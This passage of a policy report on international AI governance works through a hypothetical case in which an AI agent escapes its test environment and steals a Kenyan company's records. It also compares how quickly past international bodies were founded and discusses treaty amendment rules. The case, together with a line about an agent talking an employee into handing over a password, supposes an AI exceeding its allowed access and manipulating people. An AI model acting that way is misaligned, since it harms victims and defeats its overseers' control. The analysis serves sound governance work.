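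The Kenyan company notices strange logins and tells the national incident-response team. If the theft puts customers at real risk, it also has 72 hours to notify the data protection commissioner. The logs contain an internet address at a cloud provider but no proof that an AI agent was responsible, so officials would probably file the case as ordinary hacking.

The developer may know much more. California requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so one that led only to stolen records would not qualify. If the company sells the model in Europe, it may have to report the incident to the European Commission. But California's law does not require the state to warn a foreign victim, and a report to the Commission would not automatically reach Nairobi.

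The report would most likely get lost at this point, because neither the victim's country nor the country that has the explanation is required to pass on what it knows. Kenya's memberships do not help much, since the network compares test methods, no American developer answers to the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the September call created no body that could receive a report.

If Kenyan investigators suspect an AI agent, they need the developer's records. They can ask the US Department of Justice for help, but such requests often take many months. The developer could invite outside experts to investigate, as companies sometimes do after a security breach. METR looked into the Hugging Face case, but no law entitles it to a developer's files. The UN panel could also write a brief about Nairobi once enough facts were public.

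Suppose an investigator finds that the cause was an unchecked internet connection in the test environment. The institutes' network could add a check to its guide. A national standards body could propose one to ISO and IEC, and a member of the ITU could propose one there. The OECD could add a question to its company reports. None of them has to act, so each could reasonably wait for another. If two of them act separately, developers may get two different versions of the check.

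Aviation shows that national investigators can work together if one set of rules assigns their roles. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. If the investigators recommend a change to another country's authorities, those authorities have 90 days to say what they will do, or why they will do nothing.

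In the Nairobi case, Kenya would lead, the United States would send a representative and help obtain the records, and whoever received the recommendation would have to respond to it. This would not require a large new agency, but the US government would still have to accept the rules, and Kenya would need technical help, which the institutes could provide.

### The same case with one central body

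A central body would help most at the start. The victim and the developer would report to the same office, whose staff could match the times and internet addresses within days. Investigators could then use a treaty right to see the developer's records, and their colleagues could begin changing the standard without waiting for another organisation to propose it.

All of this depends on the United States joining. If it stayed out, the body would receive only Kenya's account and would know little more than Kenya does now.

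Bad design could do a lot of damage even if everyone joined. The World Health Organization's rules on reporting epidemics are an example. By the time SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so the rules did not require China to report SARS. The disease had spread abroad before the WHO issued a global alert in March 2003. In 2005 governments replaced the list with a duty to report any event that might become an international emergency, and they let the WHO use information from other sources.

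An AI treaty could have the same flaw. If its list of reportable incidents included only break-ins, a developer would not have to report an agent that talked an employee into handing over a password, and members might need years to amend the list. It would be even worse to require the consent of the developer's government before the body publishes anything, because that government could block the warning.

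In a divided system, if one body doesn't act on a victim's report, the victim can try another or go to the press, whose coverage may put the incident in the OECD's incident monitor. If a central body replaced those alternatives, one bad rule could suppress every report of a certain kind. Governments might also stop looking for incidents themselves, assuming the central body was doing it.

Fixing the problems in the Nairobi case would require much less centralisation than creating a full agency. A small shared office that receives and matches incident reports would close the most serious gap. It should accept reports from anyone, including victims and whistleblowers, and pass them to the countries concerned without asking the developer's government for permission. Testing, investigation and standards could stay with the bodies that already handle them, as long as each has a deadline for responding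 to what the office sends.

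## How long agreement takes

An office that receives and matches AI incident reports might need only a few dozen staff. Governments would still have to agree on whether to create it and what it may ask of them, which tends to take much longer than hiring people.

New international bodies go through up to five stages. Governments first agree on a mandate, which is a decision to create the body and a rough statement of its purpose. They then negotiate the founding text. If the text is a treaty, each country ratifies it under its own law. Next, someone appoints the experts, hires staff and finds money. Only then can the body publish its first report or standard, or carry out its first inspection.

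### Where the UN panel's 21 months went

UN members agreed to create the AI panel in the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, and the panel published its first report on 1 July 2026. The founding text took more than half of that time. Negotiators in New York worked on it for several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, and had reached a third revision by 24 June 2025.

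Negotiators were still rewriting basic points in the fourth revision. In the June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. Three weeks later, the fourth revision also limited the activities of the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. The change probably mattered to governments that feared the panel would write about weapons. The Assembly adopted the final version without a vote on 26 August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

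Choosing the 40 members took almost another six months. According to Inquirer, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed over 2,600 candidates. The American delegate complained that the choice was not transparent. Publishing reasons for each choice might have answered her complaint, but it would have taken longer.

The panel's scientists first met in March 2026, when about four-fifths of the 21 months had passed, and published four months later. The panel does not have to repeat the stages before that meeting for each report. It published thematic briefs in September and November 2026, and held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026).

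### Twelve cases compared

The numbers in brackets are months since the previous date in the row, rounded to the nearest month.

| Case | Start | Text agreed | In force or at work | First output | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI panel | Global Digital Compact, 22 Sept 2024 | Resolution, 26 Aug 2025 (11) | First meeting, March 2026 (6) | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 (4) | 21 |
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley summit, 2 Nov 2023 | No founding treaty | – | First full edition, 29 Jan 2025 (15) | 15 |
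| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposal, 26 July 2025 | Signature, 16 July 2026 (12) | Entry into force unconfirmed in early Dec 2026 | None yet | 12 to signature |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Negotiating committee meets, 4 April 2022 | Adoption, 17 May 2024 (25); open for signature, 5 Sept 2024 (4) | Not in force a year later | – | 29 to signature |
| IPCC | Request by its two UN parent bodies, June 1987 | No treaty | First session, 9 Nov 1988 (17) | First assessment, 30 Aug 1990 (22) | 39 |
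| UN climate convention | Assembly resolution, 21 Dec 1990 | Adoption, 9 May 1992 (17) | In force, 21 March 1994 (22) | First conference of the parties, 28 March 1995 (12) | 51 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Eisenhower's proposal, 8 Dec 1953 | Statute approved, 23 Oct 1956 (35) | In force, 29 July 1957 (9) | First safeguards rules, 31 Jan 1961 (42) | 86 |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | Adoption, 26 Sept 1986 (5) | In force, 27 Oct 1986 (1) | – | 6 to entry into force |
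| International Energy Agency | Washington conference, 13 Feb 1974 | Signature, 18 Nov 1974 (9) | Applied provisionally at once; in force, 19 Jan 1976 (14) | – | 9 to provisional start |
| FATF | G7 summit, 16 July 1989 | No treaty | – | 40 recommendations, April 1990 (9) | 9 |
| Typical ISO standard | Proposal | – | – | Publication | About 36 |
| EU standards for the AI Act | Commission's request, 22 May 2023 | Due 30 April 2025 (23); missed | – | Planned for late 2026 | Over 40 |

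*China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports the proposal for the World AI Cooperation Organization, and *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the signing of the agreement to establish it.

The table has only 12 cases, chosen because they resemble what governments are discussing for AI. Nearly all of them succeeded. The table omits the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology because the plan never led to an agreement. An average of the last column would therefore be too optimistic, and it would mean little anyway with so few cases that differ so much.

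The totals also depend on the starting date. In July 2023 Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, according to the UN record. Counted from that speech, the panel's first report took almost three years. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, had a preparatory committee working on AI from September 2019, and its convention opened for signature five years later.

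Economists have studied larger numbers of trade agreements. Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel found in 2016 that American trade agreements took about a year and a half on average from the start of talks to signature, and more than three and a half years to take effect. Most of these agreements had only two parties. Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose compared 88 regional trade negotiations in a 2012 paper and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. Trade talks involve tariffs on thousands of products, so a short safety agreement could be quicker to negotiate. The long delay between signature and taking effect is more likely to apply to a safety treaty too, because many of the same parliaments would have to approve it.

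### What the fast cases had in common

The agreement in the table that entered into force fastest is a binding treaty on nuclear accidents. It followed the Chernobyl accident, which Soviet officials were so slow to report that Sweden detected the radiation before Moscow announced anything. The treaty requires a government to notify other countries quickly if a nuclear accident on its territory could affect them.

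The crisis explains only part of that speed. Government experts finished a draft in four weeks that summer, helped by the fact that the IAEA already existed to host the talks and had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985. The treaty was also undemanding, since it dealt with one narrow duty and gave nobody a right to inspect a reactor. It needed the consent of only three countries to enter into force 30 days later.

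Sixteen countries founded the International Energy Agency in response to the 1973 oil embargo. They could use the OECD as a host, and they left out governments that might have slowed them down. France, which disliked the American plan, did not join until 1992.

Hatz describes how the atomic bomb led governments to seriously discuss unusually ambitious proposals, such as the Baruch Plan, between 1944 and 1951. Support then eroded because of Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. A crisis can get governments to start negotiating, but they may lose interest before they reach an agreement.

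AI now has plenty of attention. At the UN's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Support for the Finnish-Norwegian call had grown to 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November. But governments had not agreed to negotiate a treaty nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas they had adopted one five months after Chernobyl. This isn't surprising, because the break-in did far less damage.

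A small membership helps countries agree quickly, but 29 countries signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's agreement within a year. China proposed the organisation, offered it a headquarters and had no major rival in the negotiations. The agreement also leaves important matters, such as the powers of the Council's chair, to later rules. This saved time, but members will have to settle some of those matters before the organisation can do much.

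A ready host saves time mainly on staffing, but an existing office cannot settle a disagreement about its purpose. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, where 28 governments and the EU promised to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported. It then supplied the secretariat for the Safety Report, and an interim edition came out after six and a half months. The UN panel also had a host, but governments still spent 11 months arguing over its terms.

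Soft law does not need ratification, which alone took 22 months for the climate convention. The G7 launched its Hiroshima process on AI in May 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct that October. The reporting framework for the code opened 16 months later, so even with soft law, information about whether companies were complying took much longer to arrive than the agreement itself.

Technical standards are the main exception. An ISO standard needs no ratification but normally takes about three years. If a draft goes through every stage, the fixed periods for votes and comments add up to at least nine months. Experts spend most of the remaining time writing and revising.

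The EU's standards have taken longer still. The European committee had to cover risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while many existing international texts deal with risks to the organisation that uses AI. Companies also expected the standards to decide how they could comply with the law, so they had reason to argue over every clause. In October 2025, six months after the original deadline, the European standards organisations approved special measures to shorten the process.

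### AI's pace over the same months

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, gives a rough idea of how much AI can change while governments negotiate. In 2026 both Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated that it doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double 5.25 times in the 21 months from the Compact to the panel's first report, an increase of about 38 times. A model with a one-hour time horizon at the start would have a successor with a time horizon of about 38 hours at the end.

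This figure depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's first long-run estimate, published in 2025, was about seven months, which gives a factor of 8 over the same period. A doubling time of three months, close to METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024, gives a factor of 128.

METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 24 depending on how it scored cheating, a gap equal to 18 months of progress at the four-month doubling rate. The tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the answer, and a 50 per cent success rate is too low for many real jobs. A model that can complete tasks forty times longer is not necessarily forty times as dangerous, because it could become much better at long programming jobs without becoming any more likely to disobey.

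Even at the slowest of these rates, models changed a great deal between the Compact and the first report. The panel coped because governments had given it a broad subject, so its members could write about AI agents in 2026 without asking the General Assembly to amend a text from 2024. Broad wording was less useful for the Council of Europe's negotiators, who ended up with principles that give little guidance on how to test a particular model.

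The delay in founding a body occurs only once, but slow updates put its work behind repeatedly. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 between two annual reports. It would grow by about 40 per cent in the two months that the UN panel needed for its brief on loss of control, and by a factor of 512 in the three years that a typical ISO standard takes to develop.

The last number would be alarming for a standard that contained a capability threshold. It matters much less for record-keeping and checks on test environments, which stay useful when models improve. Aviation and shipping standards can take years because the aircraft and ships they cover stay in service for decades.

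### Guterres's one-year target

Guterres asked governments in November 2026 to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would not be a treaty that governments have to ratify, so a year is possible. FATF wrote its recommendations in nine months, and the G7 wrote its code in five.

But both of those groups were small and had a clear instruction from their leaders. The Global Issues report says the UN planned no negotiated outcome for Bridgetown, so governments as a whole have not yet given anyone the job of writing the framework. If the General Assembly assigned that job in March 2027 and the talks took 11 months, as they did for the AI panel, the text would be ready in February 2028, three months late. The panel's negotiators also started with an agreement in principle, which this framework lacks.

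The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call could meet the deadline by writing the first version of the framework themselves and inviting others to join. They would not have to spend time persuading the United States and China first, but the framework would start without either country.

The independent oversight that Guterres wants would take longer to set up than the text would take to agree. The UN needed almost six months to choose 40 panel members who serve part-time. People who can evaluate frontier models are scarcer, and they would also need access to the models. A framework agreed in November 2027 could specify who should do this work, but very likely no one would be doing it under the framework by then.

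Guterres has set deadlines of this kind before. In July 2023 he asked for a working group to develop options for governing AI by the end of the year, and for a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by the end of 2026 (CGTN, 2023). He could appoint the group himself, and it published an interim report that December. The ban needed the consent of governments developing such weapons, and they are still negotiating.

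The part of the plan that covers incident reporting could move faster. Xinhua reports that Guterres called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A short agreement to notify affected countries would resemble the one reached after Chernobyl, and the OECD's reporting criteria could serve as a first draft, much as the IAEA's guidelines did in 1986. Near misses would be harder to include than actual break-ins because a developer can hide them more easily and has more reason to dispute the definition.

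### Starting work before a treaty is in force

Negotiators can't do much about parliamentary calendars, but they can arrange for work to begin while parliaments deliberate.

Countries usually set up an interim body to start work or prepare for it before a new permanent organisation takes over. Countries signed the World Health Organization's constitution in July 1946, and it came into force in April 1948. In between, an Interim Commission ran international health work and helped Egypt fight a cholera epidemic in 1947. Aviation had a provisional organisation from 1945 until the permanent one took over in 1947. The IAEA's founders set up a preparatory commission that planned its budget, staff and first meetings, which helps explain why the agency could hold its first General Conference a little over two months after its statute took effect.

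The treaty banning nuclear test explosions shows how much an interim body can do. It opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force, because 44 named countries have to ratify it and several have not, including the United States and China. A preparatory commission in Vienna has nevertheless built a network of about 300 monitoring facilities, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But the commission can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

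An AI treaty that named the United States and China as required parties could stall in the same way. An interim office could still receive voluntary incident reports and test a common form for them. But it could not demand a developer's records, which the Kenyan investigators in the Nairobi example would need most.

Provisional application goes further, because countries agree to follow a treaty, or parts of it, before it formally binds them. The members of the International Energy Agency did this on the day they signed, as far as their existing laws allowed. They could start building their emergency oil-sharing system without waiting 14 months for the treaty to enter into force.

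This works best for duties a government can carry out under existing law. An energy ministry could report its oil stocks straight away. An American administration could probably agree to pass on incident reports it receives, but it could not force developers to file new ones unless Congress or a state had given it that power. Provisional arrangements can also last much longer than anyone intended. Countries applied the 1947 tariff agreement provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced the arrangement in 1995.

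### Updating a treaty without starting again

Negotiators can put the details of a treaty in an annex that is easier to amend. In civil aviation, the main convention sets out general duties and its annexes hold the technical standards. Expert panels draft a change, and the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts it by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after about three months unless a majority of member states disapprove. A country that cannot comply must tell the organisation how its practice differs, so that pilots and airlines know.

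The UNESCO convention against doping in sport lists banned substances in an annex, which the World Anti-Doping Agency revises every year because athletes switch to new drugs. The new list becomes part of the convention unless two-thirds of the parties object. An AI treaty could update its list of reportable incidents the same way, so that adding a new kind of attack would not take years.

Computing thresholds are more sensitive, because a small change can decide which companies a treaty covers. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer offers a possible rule. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The new limit binds all parties after six months without ratification, though adding a new chemical still requires it. Under a similar rule for AI, the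 parties could vote to lower or raise an agreed threshold, but would have to ratify any extension to a new type of system.

Shipping has the best-known solution to slow ratification. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments agreed on six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none came into force. Most governments did not oppose the changes but had no urgent reason to put them through their own procedures.

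The 1974 convention reversed the default with a rule called tacit acceptance. An amendment to most of the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's tonnage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this rule to introduce security requirements for ships and ports. They adopted the requirements in December 2002 and made them binding in July 2004, less than 19 months later.

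If negotiators copied the tonnage rule for AI but replaced tonnage with computing power, the United States could block any amendment alone. No country can do that in shipping, because none has half the world's merchant fleet. Negotiators could leave out the computing power threshold, but the American government might then refuse to join.

Tacit acceptance would require a reluctant government to object openly and by a deadline, whereas under the older system it could avoid a standard by doing nothing. A country that objects to a shipping amendment in time can still stay outside it. Parliaments would lose some control, because they approve the treaty once and officials can then agree to new duties that no legislature has voted on. The more an annex contains, the more carefully a parliament will want to read the original treaty, which could lengthen the first ratification.

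All these amendment rules apply only once a treaty is in force. Even then, the shipping rule normally allows at least a year for objections and another six months before an amendment applies. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow more than twentyfold in those 18 months. The treaty could therefore require developers to use current test methods but let the AI safety institutes set those methods, because the institutes can revise their guidance without parliamentary approval.
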